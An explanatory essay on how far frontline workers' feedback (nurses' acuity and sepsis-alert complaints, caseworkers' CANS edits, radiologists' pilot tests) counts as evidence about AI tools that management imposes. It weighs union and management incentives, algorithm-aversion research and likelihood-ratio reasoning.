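# Frontline worker feedback as evidence about the quality of AI tools imposed by management

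## What staff feedback is and which tools it judges

Employers increasingly tell patent examiners, care assessors, nurses and doctors to work with software that scores, ranks, flags or drafts. These frontline staff, who handle individual cases or patients, give feedback on the software in surveys, on union forms and in conversation, and sometimes by refusing to follow it. Their accounts often disagree with the figures that vendors and managers publish. Staff reports deserve weight because staff see the tools used on real cases, but it is hard to judge how much weight, because staff also have jobs, habits and bargaining positions to defend.

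Michael Kennedy is a nurse in a neurological intensive care unit in San Diego. Until 2018, he and his colleagues answered a questionnaire about each patient (how many medications, whether intravenous or crushed, what kind of line). The answers determined whether the patient's acuity, the amount of nursing care they needed, was rated low, medium or high. More high-acuity patients meant more nurses on the shift. Then the hospital bought a program from Epic, its electronic records supplier, that computes a score from the patient's chart. Kennedy told Isobel Cockerell, a journalist at Coda, that staff learned of the change from an email. A nurse who judged a patient too sick to share a nurse with anyone else might now look up the score and find 240, on a scale with no maximum and no line between medium and high. She could not argue that the score was too low, because nobody on the ward knew what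 it meant. This account comes from one nurse, a union member, and the article includes no reply from the hospital.

Acuity tools are software that scores how much nursing a patient needs and often sets staffing. In its magazine, National Nurses United (2024), the largest American union of registered nurses, says the system usually reviews nurses' charting every four to five hours and predicts the staffing for the next shift. *After a pause, the workload intensity forecaster returns*, from the hospital group Asante, confirms that most of the workload values in Asante's tool come directly from the chart. So when a nurse is too busy to chart, the score is low and fewer nurses are assigned to the next shift. Some care also has no good place in the chart. Nurses at Kaiser Permanente, a large Californian health system, say the score undercounts continuous bladder irrigation, which keeps a nurse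 going in and out of the room for hours.

### Tools that staff cannot decline

A deployment is imposed when management introduces a tool that staff did not choose and cannot freely decline, even if management consults them about it. In Kaiser Permanente's *KP-CNA Bargaining Update #15*, the company offered nurses paid time to discuss the rollout of Epic's acuity score, the training and a way to raise concerns. It had already told the union that the score would replace the old system, and it cited its contractual right to introduce new technology.

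Management's rules on using AI tools vary a good deal in strictness. In *Advance Notice of Change to the MPEP*, a memo about the US patent office's examining manual, Hanlon (2025) told examiners to run an AI similarity search on every plant or utility application and to record the search. The memo does not require them to cite what the search returns.

Australian aged-care assessors must also accept their tool's answer. They interview older people and enter the findings in the Integrated Assessment Tool, whose algorithm assigns a level of funding for care at home. According to My Aged Care's *Assessor Portal User Guide 6* (2026), the software lets assessors swap one ongoing funding level for another, but they "must not undertake this action" and the officials who sign off must not approve it. Assessors may still move someone to a short-term pathway, such as restorative care, if they give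 a reason. Liao reports in Aged Care Guide that early guidance had promised assessors an override, but they no longer had that permission by launch.

Clinicians may feel bound to follow an alert even when official policy lets them override it. UC Davis Health, a Californian hospital system, describes the steps that follow an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, as recommended, not required. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI* recounts how Melissa Beebe, a nurse there, disagreed with one such alert but still felt she had to follow it: "I just have to do it," she said. The patient's test came back negative. Where nurses feel as Beebe did, a low number of refusals is very weak evidence of what they think of the alerts.

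Some of these tools are not AI in the usual sense. The Australian tool runs on a rules-based algorithm, according to ANAO, the national audit office. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), an inventory built partly from focus groups with nurses, leaves out scoring tools that assign points by criteria experts have fixed in advance, and mainly covers systems that learn patterns from data. For weighing staff feedback, the distinction matters mostly when someone checks a complaint. Anyone who has the written rules can trace the complaint to the rule behind it, which is not possible with a learned model. That advantage is lost if the institution doesn't share the rules. In October 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the Australian government, called the rules-based assessment tool a "technological black box", according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman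 Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026).

### What each side produces

Staff feedback is anything staff report about a tool. Its forms differ in what they can show, because people produce them for different reasons.

| Staff feedback | Who produces it | Purpose | What it records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey answer | Staff, to questions that a union, employer or consultancy wrote | To support a campaign or plan a rollout | An opinion |
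| Objection form | A nurse who takes an assignment under protest | To put the supervisor on notice and protect the nurse's licence | An event |
| Grievance | An employee or union, under a contract | To make the employer keep the contract | An alleged breach of contract |
| Union report | Union officers and researchers | To win contract terms, laws or members | Opinions and events that the union selected |
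| Override | Whoever is handling the case | To get that case right | A single decision |
| Informal talk | Colleagues | To warn, grumble or swap workarounds | Opinions and events, mostly with no written trace |

Surveys about similar worries can serve opposite purposes. In a National Nurses United survey, most nurses who worked with a computed acuity score said it did not match their own assessment. The union published the survey with a call to pause AI in health care. The consultancy McKinsey also found that nurses worried about accuracy, but presented the finding under a heading about how to "encourage buy-in".

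The objection form records more than a survey does. On National Nurses United's *Assignment Despite Objection* (ADO) form, a nurse who has already objected verbally to the supervisor writes down the problem, its effect on patients and the supervisor's response. One tick box covers both technology that interferes with professional judgement and technology that "does not work as intended". A tool can work as its makers intended and still interfere with a nurse's judgement, so a tally of ticks doesn't show which problem nurses had. National Nurses United's *How the ADO Works* lists among the form's purposes helping a committee spot trends and shifting responsibility back to management. A nurse who fears blame for a bad shift therefore has reason to file whether or not the software caused it.

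Grievances cover a narrower range of complaints. Under *Article 8 Staffing* of the University of California's contract with the California Nurses Association, nurses cannot take disputes over acuity to grievance or arbitration. Chronic problems go to a committee, then to a review panel, and finally to a panel of three whose neutral chair can impose a decision. A manager counting grievances under this contract would probably find almost none about acuity scores, even if the scores were poor.

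A disagreement is a case in which a worker's judgement differs from a tool's output, and an override is a disagreement that ends with the worker's judgement replacing the output. Adam Hart, an emergency nurse in Nevada, refused to give fluids to a woman whom the hospital's system had flagged for sepsis, because he had seen her dialysis catheter and feared that the fluid would end up in her lungs. A doctor stepped in and ordered a drug to raise her blood pressure. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* presents the case as a vindication of Hart. His reasoning was sound, but nobody knows what the fluids would have done to her.

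Adjudication addresses that gap by deciding after the fact, through an independent check or a known outcome, whether the worker or the tool was right. Beebe's negative test adjudicated one alert. UCLA Health's *Nurses’ feedback drives evolution of workload acuity tool* describes adjudication in bulk. In early 2024, nurses there filled in 1,467 surveys comparing their own view of a patient with the acuity score, and 174 did not match. Nurse volunteers checked the mismatches against the charts and returned 112 reviews. They found late or missing documentation, transfusions already finished, psychosocial work that nobody had charted, and patients who had just arrived or left. Most of those causes lie in the chart, but that does not fully clear the tool, because a score that needs prompt charting is worse on a ward where nobody has time to chart.

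Staff feedback contrasts with vendor figures, which are performance numbers that a tool's maker publishes, usually from its own test data, and with management figures, which the deploying institution collects.

| Figure | Who produces it | Purpose | What it records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test score | The vendor | To sell the tool | How well outputs fitted known answers in past cases |
| Usage count | The institution | To show that staff have taken the tool up | That staff ran the tool |
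| Time saved | The institution or vendor | To justify the cost | An estimate of hours, with or without the time spent checking |
| Complaint total | The institution, a minister or a watchdog | To reassure, or to press for an inquiry | How many people complained |

A common test score for tools that flag or rank is the AUC (area under the curve), which is 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen true case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. If two patients with sepsis score 8 and 4, and three without it score 5, 3 and 1, the septic patient scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one septic and one non-septic patient, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. If every score is then halved, the AUC stays the same, but a hospital that sounds the alarm at 4 now catches one septic patient instead of both. Similarly, an acuity tool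 that gave every patient half the staff hours they needed could rank patients perfectly by need and still leave every shift understaffed.

Management figures tend to be easier to misread. The patent office's chief information officer has pointed out that 30% of references come from the AI search. *Patent Examiner AI Searches* (National Law Review, 2025) reports that figure alongside examiners' doubts about the quality of the results. Where use is compulsory, a usage count mostly measures compliance. Kaiser Permanente celebrated collecting 2,023 nurse validations of its acuity score against a goal of 1,500, but that number doesn't show what the nurses found. At Mount Sinai in New York, the director of the cardiac catheterisation lab credits an AI agent that phones patients with saving more than 200 nursing hours in five months. That is about ten hours a week, perhaps a quarter of one full-time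 post, and a nurse there testified that staff still have to check the agent's work.

Complaint totals can be used to defend a tool or to criticize it. According to Aged Care Insite's *Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), the responsible Australian minister insisted in March that complaints about the tool were minimal, but by late April the Ombudsman was investigating after a surge in them. Neither the low count nor the surge means much without the total number of cases. Even a complaint rate equals the error rate only if everyone with a wrong result complains and nobody else does.

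### Four things that "quality" can mean

People who argue over whether a tool is good are often arguing about different properties of it.

Accuracy is whether a tool's output is right in each case. University of Michigan researchers tested Epic's sepsis model at their own hospital and found that it missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis and raised alerts on thousands who did not, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*. Epic disputes the findings.

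A tool's effect on outcomes is whether patients or claimants end up better off. Epic defends its sepsis model partly on these grounds, citing clinical studies in which the model improved outcomes. The model could miss most cases and still improve outcomes if the patients it does catch get treated sooner. However, the Michigan team found that it picked up only 7% of the septic patients whose antibiotics were late, the group in which an alert could have helped.

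A tool's effect on workload is how much work it adds or removes for the people who use it. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at Kaiser Permanente, estimates that about half the alerts from a central monitoring team are false. Hospital policy requires bedside staff to evaluate every alert.

A tool is fair if it treats similar cases alike and its errors don't affect some groups more than others. Nurses at UC Davis Health raised the second point when they asked how a wearable monitor would perform on different body types.

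The Australian tool assigns two people in the same circumstances the same funding level if it is given the same answers about them. The health department defends this standardisation as a way to share limited money consistently and equitably. But if the rules leave out something that matters, they leave it out for everyone, and the results are consistent but wrong. Assessors say they meet such cases, but how often is unknown because the Ombudsman's investigation did not test whether the classifications were clinically correct.

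Whether a score is accurate depends on what it is meant to measure. Kaiser Permanente says that Epic's score "accurately reflects the care provided". Craig Cedotal, a paediatric oncology nurse at one of its hospitals, told the union magazine that the score is "more a snapshot of what we've done" than a reflection of what is needed. The two statements are compatible because the company is talking about past care and the nurse about the next shift.

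### When a report counts as evidence

A report counts as evidence that a tool is bad only so far as it is likelier when the tool is bad than when it is good. The ratio of those two chances does the work. Multiply the odds that the tool was bad, as they stood before the report, by the ratio, and the result is the odds after it. With invented numbers, starting from even odds:

- Staff would complain 90% of the time about a bad tool and 75% about a good one: the ratio is 1.2, and the chance that the tool is bad rises from 50% to about 55%.
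- Staff would complain 60% of the time about a bad tool and 10% about a good one: the ratio is 6, and the chance rises from 50% to about 86%.

The staff in the first line complain more, and their complaints are much weaker evidence. Additional complaints help less than one might hope, because a hundred nurses who all heard the same talk at the same meeting provide something closer to one report than to a hundred. Detail helps more, because even a nurse who distrusts her employer whatever the software does is unlikely to report that the score omits bladder irrigation if it plainly counts it.

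Under the University of California contract, an absence of grievances about acuity is about as likely when the acuity score is bad as when it is good, so it is almost no evidence of the score's quality. A high usage count for a compulsory tool is also almost no evidence of quality, because staff have to use the tool whether or not it is good.

People who apply this test to staff feedback as a whole, explicitly or not, take one of three positions. National Nurses United and its allies hold that staff reports are the best evidence of how a tool performs, because staff see the patient and the output side by side. Sceptics hold that the reports mostly reflect attitudes and interests, such as distrust of management or fear for jobs, and would be much the same if the tool were good. Others hold that a report is a reason to open an investigation and that only the investigation can settle the matter.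 UCLA Health's chart reviews are an example of this third approach.

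## The view that staff reports are the best evidence of real performance

National Nurses United holds that nurses are better than software at spotting patients who are about to get worse. "We outperform them because we use knowledge and intuition," Michelle Mahon, the union's assistant director of nursing practice, says in Fierce Healthcare's *National Nurses United pushes back against deployment of 'unproven' AI in healthcare*. The union argues that nurses notice small changes in how a patient looks, while the vital signs of children and old people may not change until it is too late. It concludes that a nurse's judgement should prevail over an algorithm's, and that hospitals should stop using any tool that nobody has shown to be safe.

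The view can rest on the more modest claim that nurses are the best witnesses of how the software performs, even if they do not outperform it. Vendors usually test a tool against past records, so the test misses whatever the records leave out. Staff have the patient in front of them and can see some of what is missing.

### Staff see the case as well as the score

At Jeff Breslin's hospital in Michigan, the records system compiles the handover between nursing shifts, which used to be a conversation. *Risky Business* (Hwang, 2024), an article in the union's magazine, describes a handover that left out a drug because a colleague had charted it in an unusual place. Breslin, who has worked there for 29 years, knew which drugs a patient with that condition would normally get, so he searched the notes and found the entry. He says he could otherwise have given a harmful dose. Checking the handover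 against the parts of the chart it draws on would probably have found no mistake.

Caseworkers describe the same gap. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) reports on two years at a child-welfare agency in Wisconsin, where Saxena sat in on 80 team meetings and interviewed 20 staff, most of them supervisors and senior consultants. The state requires the agency to use CANS (Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths). Caseworkers rate a foster child on 104 items, and an algorithm turns the ratings into recommended mental health services, a level of foster home and a rate of pay for the foster parents. Saxena and Guha count any system that computes an output from data as an algorithm, whether or not it uses machine learning.

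CANS covers the child's behaviour over the past 30 days. One consultant described a child who becomes severely ill around the holidays every year, so that a foster parent has to give up work. A rating done in summer cannot show that. A therapist pointed out that children often behave worse when they start therapy, because they have begun to face what happened to them. On CANS, such a child appears not to improve. The therapist objected to the decisions based on the scores, but not to colleagues using the questionnaire to share what they know, which was its original purpose.

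### Staff see the inputs going wrong

The union complains that late charting lowers the acuity score, which leaves the next shift with fewer staff. This complaint describes a feedback loop, because the smaller shift then charts even later.

The size of the shortfall depends on how much care has no place in the chart and how much more goes uncharted when the ward is short-staffed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a ward needs 100 hours of nursing per shift, five of them for care that has no place in the chart, and that the hospital staffs exactly to the software's score. For every hour the ward is short, another half hour of care is still uncharted when the software runs. The first score is 95, so the next shift is 5 hours short. The following scores are 7.5 and then 8.75 hours too low, and the shortfall levels off at 10 hours, twice the care that had no place in the chart. In general,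 if *u* hours have no place in the chart and each missing hour leaves *k* hours uncharted, the shortfall levels off at *u*/(1 − *k*) when *k* is below 1. If *k* is 1 or more, it grows every shift until somebody intervenes.

Both quantities have some support. Deb Quinto Capistrano, a nurse at Kaiser Permanente in San Francisco, told Hwang that she teaches patients from admission onwards but the score credits her only once a discharge is under way. Nurses at another Kaiser hospital say the score counts none of the hours nurses spend preparing and double-checking before a child arrives for chemotherapy. Support for late charting also comes from outside the union. *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration* (Arvelo, Shipley and colleagues, 2026) gives late entries, especially on busy shifts, as a reason why warning scores lag behind patients' conditions.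 UCLA Health's reviewers also traced some of their mismatches to late or missing documentation.

The evidence for the last link, from a low score to an understaffed shift, comes mainly from nurses' accounts. Allysha Shin, an intensive care nurse at Keck Medicine in Los Angeles, told Hwang that hours for resource nurses, who help out across the unit, shrank after the hospital adopted an acuity system called Clairvia. Her unit can take six to eight admissions in a shift, but managers replied that they would staff only for the patients already there. Even a perfectly accurate score would not change that policy. A hospital could measure the loop by comparing each shift's score when managers set the staffing with the score computed later from the completed chart.

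### Staff repair failures, and the figures look better for it

Because Breslin found the missing entry, his patient came to no harm, and the failure probably left no trace in the hospital's figures. Staff at the child-welfare agency routinely make up for their tool's failures in a similar way. Before the holidays, they raise the scores of the child who falls ill each year. When CANS recommends a residential centre and none has a bed, they change the scores until the algorithm recommends an available placement. Saxena and Guha call this repair work. An auditor who compared recommendations with actual placements would find good agreement, and only the staff could explain that they had edited the inputs to produce it.

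Caseworkers also inflate scores for reasons that have little to do with the algorithm's mistakes. They do it because foster parents' basic pay is low, or because the parents might otherwise give the child up. One supervisor said that foster parents press for the rate they got for their last child. These edits are evidence about the state's pay rates more than about whether CANS measures need correctly. But they do reveal a flaw that no accuracy figure would show, which is that foster parents earn less when their good care helps a child settle and the score falls.

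The same staff spoke well of 7ei ("seven essential ingredients"), a tool their agency built. Teams use it to score a case in seven areas, such as the child's relationships, and follow the scores over time. Sixteen of the 20 people interviewed said CANS had harmed social work practice, while 15 said their decisions started from 7ei. People who dislike algorithms in general would have complained about both. But the agency also gave staff a great deal of training and expert supervision in 7ei, and they may have been praising that support.

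### Staff might notice drift first

Drift is the loss of accuracy that occurs when patients, equipment or record-keeping change and the model does not. *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021) followed radiology tools that did not change after approval, because American rules at the time required a new round of approval for any adjustment. Staff use a tool every day and a hospital may review it once a year, so staff ought to notice drift first.

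This is the least well supported of the mechanisms. Hwang's article has examples of most other kinds of failure but none of drift. Staff would surely notice a sudden break, such as a software update that empties a field, but a slow decline is harder to see. If a nurse looks after two patients with sepsis a month and the alert's catch rate falls from 80% to 60%, she would see about ten misses a year instead of five, and could easily put the increase down to bad luck. Fifty such nurses would together see 40 misses a month instead of 20, but the rise would be clear only if someone added up their reports.

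### Evidence that nurses' judgement carries information

Matthew McHugh and Amy Witkoski Stimpfel (2012) used survey answers from California, Florida, New Jersey and Pennsylvania to test whether nurses' general opinion of their hospital matches what happens to patients. Over 16,000 nurses from almost 400 hospitals took part, according to Infection Control Today. They rated the quality of nursing care in their unit from excellent to poor. According to *New RWJF Study*, a summary from AFT, a union that represents nurses as well as teachers, each additional ten percentage points of nurses answering "excellent" went with 5% lower odds of death among surgical patients and 5% lower odds of "failure to rescue", meaning death after a complication. Where 20 surgical patients in 1,000 die, 5% lower odds means about 19 deaths.

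That is a modest difference per step, but hospitals can differ by several steps. The ratings also tracked patients' opinions and whether heart attack patients got aspirin on arrival. The study compares hospitals at one period, so it can't show what nurses were responding to. Ratings were higher where working conditions were good, and nurses may have been judging staffing, which also affects deaths. That hardly matters for the union's purposes, since the ratings were informative either way.

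Studies of nurses' worry look more closely at individual patients, but the early ones were prone to hindsight bias. *Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients*, a 2015 review, concluded that nurses often describe worry before vital signs change. However, the studies it covered all looked back at past cases, and a nurse whose patient has collapsed may well remember being worried.

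At the Mayo Clinic, Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues (2019), in *The fifth vital sign?*, removed that problem by having nurses record their worry in advance. Nurses on four wards scored each patient from 0 to 4 at the start of the shift and whenever their view changed. The scores stayed out of the medical record. The team collected forms for 31,159 patient-shifts, 93% of those expected. Three reviewers, who did not know the nurses' scores, then examined all 492 occasions on which a nurse had signalled that a patient was getting worse. At least two reviewers agreed with the nurse in 380 cases (77%). The figure was 68% for nurses in their first year and 79% for the rest.

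The results also fit the ratio test for evidence. A worry score of 3 or 4 had a likelihood ratio of 17.8 for transfer to intensive care within 24 hours, raising the chance of a transfer from 0.15% on an ordinary day to 2.6%. For a score of 4, the ratio was 40.4 and the chance 5.8%. The AUC was 0.92, better than that of most published early warning scores, which hospitals compute from vital signs and similar data. Some of this is circular, because nurses called a doctor or other clinician 97% of the time when their worry rose to 3, and the call may have led to the transfer. This problem affects the reviewers' verdicts less, though the reviewers read charts that the worried nurses had helped write. Mayo also hires its nurses selectively, so other hospitals might see lower numbers.

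### A warning system built on nurses' behaviour

Nurses who are worried about a patient take vital signs more often, or in the middle of the night, and give more of the drugs that doctors prescribe for use as needed. These actions are recorded in the patient's chart. *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2021) describes the design of a system that uses these records. A statistical model weighs how often nurses record and comment on vital signs, which drugs they give or withhold, and what they write in their notes. The system then shows each patient as green, yellow or red in the list that doctors and nurses use. In tests on past records, it gave warning 42 hours earlier than a standard score computed from the vital signs themselves.

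The trial, published in Nature Medicine in April 2025, randomised wards because doctors and nurses move between patients and would have carried the information from one group to the other. It ran for a year on 74 wards in two American health systems, with more than 60,000 patients. On wards with CONCERN, patients had a 35.6% lower risk of dying and stays were 11.2% shorter than on wards with usual care. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* adds that the risk of sepsis was 7.5% lower and transfers to intensive care were about 25% more likely, which would make sense if staff were moving patients before it was too late.

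Nurses on the comparison wards presumably worried just as much, but their wards had no display that showed the worry to everyone. The trial is good evidence that nurses know things about patients that their colleagues would otherwise act on late or not at all. It doesn't measure nurses' knowledge alone, because the CONCERN wards also got training and a new display, and the team that built the system ran the trial. Kelly Gleason, a nurse researcher at Johns Hopkins who was not involved, says in CODEX's *Q&A with Kelly Gleason, PhD, RN, FAAN, on the CONCERN study* that aides, doctors and frightened relatives can also prompt the extra checks, and that nurses on hectic shifts may record vital signs late. CONCERN therefore depends on the chart, much like the acuity scores that nurses complain about.

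Later studies measured how much staff behaviour adds to the usual data. Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features*, used records of 63,285 intensive care patients from American hospitals to predict death or cardiac arrest 12 hours ahead. Of the patients they flagged using vital signs alone, 12% died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 19% using only the frequency of nurses' observations and 26% using both.

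Arvelo and colleagues tested whether the pager messages that staff at Vanderbilt University Medical Center send one another could predict patient deterioration. On their own, the messages predicted deterioration within 12 hours less well than Epic's score, with an AUC of 0.72 against 0.77. Combining the two raised the AUC to 0.80. Within six hours of an event, the combination caught 27% of cases, compared with 18% for Epic's score alone.

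These results support the modest claim better than Mahon's. Nurses have information that the software lacks, and the best predictions come from using both. A pager message conveys only a small part of what a nurse thinks, so the Vanderbilt result doesn't show that Epic's score predicts better than nurses do.

### Radiologists who tested the software itself

For 11 months in 2019, Lebovitz and colleagues followed 23 radiologists with management duties at a large American hospital and sat in on 31 meetings about whether to adopt AI. The radiologists were interested in five tools because of their high published accuracy. Two looked for breast cancer, one estimated a child's age from a hand X-ray, one sorted chest X-rays by urgency and one outlined brain tumours. The hospital tested the tools on its own cases, with its own experts supplying the right answers, and none met expectations. One radiologist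 said of the tumour outlines, "The segmentation is atrocious! It takes half the scalp with it."

Lebovitz and colleagues explain the gap by distinguishing "know-what" from "know-how". Developers had trained the models on experts' final answers, the know-what. The training data left out the know-how radiologists use to reach those answers, such as weighing one kind of scan against another.

The radiologists wanted the tools to work because they hoped to get through more cases, so prejudice is unlikely to explain their disappointment. The standard used to judge the tools is a weaker point. For bone age, the right answer was the average of two senior radiologists' opinions, though specialists disagree with one another and even with their own earlier readings on this task. One of the hospital's radiologists wondered whether the tool had learned a different standard, but that can't explain the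 scalp error. The radiologists were also free to turn the tools down and tested them in organised trials on local cases, while most staff who complain about an imposed tool can do much less.

The tools were image classifiers from 2019, so their failures are weak evidence about the accuracy of current systems. *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools*, by Levina, Lebovitz and Lifshitz-Assaf, later drew advice for managers from the same pilots. CONCERN adds the finding that developers can put traces of know-how into a model if they build it from what staff do.

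### Judging patients and judging software

The main objection to this view is that most of the evidence for it concerns workers' skill at their jobs, not their skill at judging software. A nurse may be excellent at telling which patients are in danger and still be a poor judge of a program. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she and the software each answer yes or no for 1,000 patients, that she is right 90% of the time and the software 80%, and that their mistakes are unrelated. They disagree about 260 patients and she is right about 180 of them, so her complaints deserve to be heard. If the software is right 95% of the time, they disagree about 140 patients and she is right about only 45. She is just as good a nurse in both cases, and she can't tell from her experience of a single disagreement which kind of software she has.

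She may find out afterwards, and how soon she does probably determines whether her skill with patients carries over to software. Romero-Brufau and colleagues attribute nurses' pattern recognition to repeated observation and to rapid, consistent feedback. A nurse gets such feedback on some tools. By the end of a shift she knows whether there were enough nurses, and when the test comes back she knows whether a sepsis alarm was false. Melissa Beebe, the UC Davis nurse, told Hwang that patients she had sent to intensive care never set off the alert. Her account is consistent with the Michigan researchers' finding that Epic's model missed two thirds of sepsis cases, although the union's magazine had every reason to pick a nurse whose experience fitted the research.

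In other jobs, feedback comes slowly or not at all. A patent examiner who relies on an AI search seldom learns which documents it missed. A caseworker may wait years to learn whether a placement was right, and will never know how the alternative would have gone.

Staff can also share a tool's mistakes. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* compares the notes that caseworkers in Washington State wrote with the risk forms they filled in for the same families. The form, WARM, is a structured checklist with no machine learning. In nearly a third of the cases where the notes described an unsafe home, the form recorded no risk from the home, so the notes contained information that the score lacked. But the strongest predictor of a family's overall risk rating was the caseworker's opinion of how well the parents cooperated with the agency. A caseworker who marks a family as dangerous because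 the parents are hostile will get a score that matches her opinion, so she will see no error to report.

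## The view that staff reports mostly reflect attitudes and interests

A caseworker who makes the same mistakes as her AI tool will report too few of the tool's errors. People who doubt staff feedback worry instead that staff exaggerate real errors, or had reasons to complain before they saw any.

Hospital leaders and vendors seldom set out their argument in full, but combined with research on resistance to algorithms, it is roughly as follows. People judge software more harshly than colleagues for the same errors. Staff whose jobs or discretion are at risk have reason to look for faults, and their unions use the faults they publish as leverage in bargaining. Complaints are most common early on, while staff are still learning the tool. Staff often defend habits as professional judgement. If all of this is right, a good tool draws nearly as many complaints as a bad one.

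### People punish algorithms for errors they forgive in humans

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it does better than people. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) tested for it in five experiments with 2,367 participants. In three, participants played a business school's admissions officer, reading a short profile of a real past applicant and predicting how well that student had done compared with classmates. The researchers had built a statistical model from the same data to predict the same thing. In the other two, participants ranked American states by number of airline passengers.

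In the main design, participants were randomly assigned to four groups. One group made practice forecasts and saw how far off they were. Another saw the model's forecasts and how far off those were, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or a person's (in most of the experiments, their own) would decide their cash bonus.

The model was the better bet every time. People's errors were 15–29% larger than the model's on the students and 90–97% larger on the states. Yet participants who had seen the model perform were less likely to bet on it than those who had not, while seeing a person make mistakes did not significantly reduce betting on the person. Of the 741 participants who saw both perform, 610 saw the model do better. They were still less likely to choose it than people who had never seen it perform, although in one experiment the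 difference was not statistically significant.

The participants' beliefs about the model are more useful for judging staff reports than their choices. In the larger airline experiment, those who had seen both their own forecasts and the model's correctly put their own average error at 8.3 ranks, but put the model's at 6.5 when it was really 4.4. They overstated the model's error by about half but still knew it was more accurate than they were. Watching the model also made people's expectations of it more realistic. People who had seen no forecasts expected it to place 30 of the 50 states exactly right, while those who had watched it expected about 15, and the true figure was 6. A nurse who says a tool makes more mistakes than the hospital promised could therefore easily be right, but aversion is likely to mislead her about whether the ward would do better without it.

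The participants were students and paid online workers with no job at stake. Aversion to algorithms may well be stronger on a hospital ward. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) cites earlier research in which experts in a field resisted algorithms more than other people did. In a laboratory experiment, *When it really matters* (2026) found that people became less willing to use a clearly better algorithm when the decision was especially important.

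Other studies limit or reverse this finding. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people prefer algorithmic to human judgement. The two results are easier to reconcile than they look, because participants in the 2015 experiments who had not seen the model at work also had more confidence in it than in the human forecaster. Watching it work lowered that confidence. Staff who use a tool every day are more like the participants who watched the model, because they have seen many of the tool's errors.

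Two large reviews from 2025 find that aversion to AI is modest and depends on the task. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled 440 results from consumer studies covering 76,142 people and found an average aversion of 0.21 standard deviations. At that size, someone judging an AI would be less favourable than someone judging the alternative about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no aversion. They also say the aversion is changing fast and is often an artefact of how researchers study it. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) covers more than 160 studies and, according to MIT Sloan's summary, finds that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans and the task does not call for personal treatment.

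Nurses would say that their work fails both conditions, so the review predicts that they will be averse to AI. That does not settle whether they are prejudiced. The foster child in Wisconsin who fell ill around the holidays every year did need personal treatment. Some harshness towards software is also sensible, because a single absurd mistake, such as a tumour outline that includes the scalp, suggests that the program lacks knowledge every radiologist has.

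Some of the harshness may also come from novelty. *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors* (Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler, 2025) examined how the bias depends on which method people regard as conventional. If familiarity offsets the bias, hostility to a tool should fade as the tool becomes the ordinary way of working. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a review of economic experiments from 2020 to 2026, found that people underuse good AI because it is opaque, threatens their autonomy or comes from an institution they distrust, and that they also over-rely on deficient AI.

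### Staff and unions have something to gain

Dietvorst and colleagues found a hint that self-interest matters. Participants were more willing to bet on the model when the alternative was a stranger's forecasts than when it was their own, so people may be more averse to an algorithm that would replace them. The evidence is tentative because it comes from comparing separate experiments.

The interests of nurses' unions are easier to see, since publicized faults in AI tools give them some leverage when they bargain over AI. National Nurses United's *A.I.’s impact on nursing and health care* complains of faulty alerts and, on the same page, warns that hospitals will use AI to displace nurses from patient care. Announcing a protest at Kaiser Permanente, National Nurses United (2024) demanded that workers be "empowered to decide whether and how AI is deployed". According to Kaiser Permanente's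 account of one bargaining session, the union asked for one more nurse per shift in every hospital on the same day that the company offered contract language about the rollout of Epic's acuity score. The Markup's *Kaiser Permanente nurses say technology is making their jobs — and patient care* (2026) reported that AI was likely to be an issue in new contract talks for 25,000 nurses, who had already held a one-day strike over AI in March.

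The ratio test can measure how much a motive weakens a complaint. In the earlier example, staff would complain 60% of the time about a bad tool and 10% of the time about a good one. Suppose a contract dispute also leads half of those who would otherwise have kept quiet to complain. Staff now complain 80% of the time about a bad tool and 55% of the time about a good one, so the ratio drops from 6 to about 1.5. If the chance that the tool is bad was 50% before the complaint, it rises to 59% afterward, compared with 86% without the dispute. The complaint is much weaker evidence that the tool is bad, but it is still evidence, and a motive doesn't weaken a claim that someone can check. A union also has some reason to bargain over real faults, since the employer holds the records and could refute an invented one.

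Managers sometimes respond to workers' presumed motives rather than their claims. When Melissa Beebe, the UC Davis nurse, said that a tool monitoring vital signs often gave false alarms, a hospital spokesperson called this "fear-mongering" and said that the technology would not take jobs, according to *Why nurses are protesting AI* in Becker's Hospital Review. The hospital could have answered her complaint by publishing the share of alarms that proved false.

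Managers also have an interest in justifying their tools and defending their budgets. Seven current and former nurses from Kaiser's patient advice call centres told The Markup that managers routinely criticise them for calls longer than 15 minutes and that call time counts towards their monthly scores. Kaiser says that it does not use average call time to assess performance. Both sides would gain from being believed, but the monthly scores would show whether call time counts.

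### Early complaints reflect the cost of learning

New tools often work badly at first because staff have not yet learned to use them. *Incorporating a real-time automatic alerting system based on electronic medical records* describes a Korean hospital where software monitored patients' charts and alerted a rapid-response team. Over about a year it raised 7,523 alerts, and the team acted on 14.8%. Most false alarms came from data-entry mistakes. Those mistakes accounted for 78.9% of alerts in December 2016 and 59.3% a year later, so staff who judged the system in its first month saw it at its worst.

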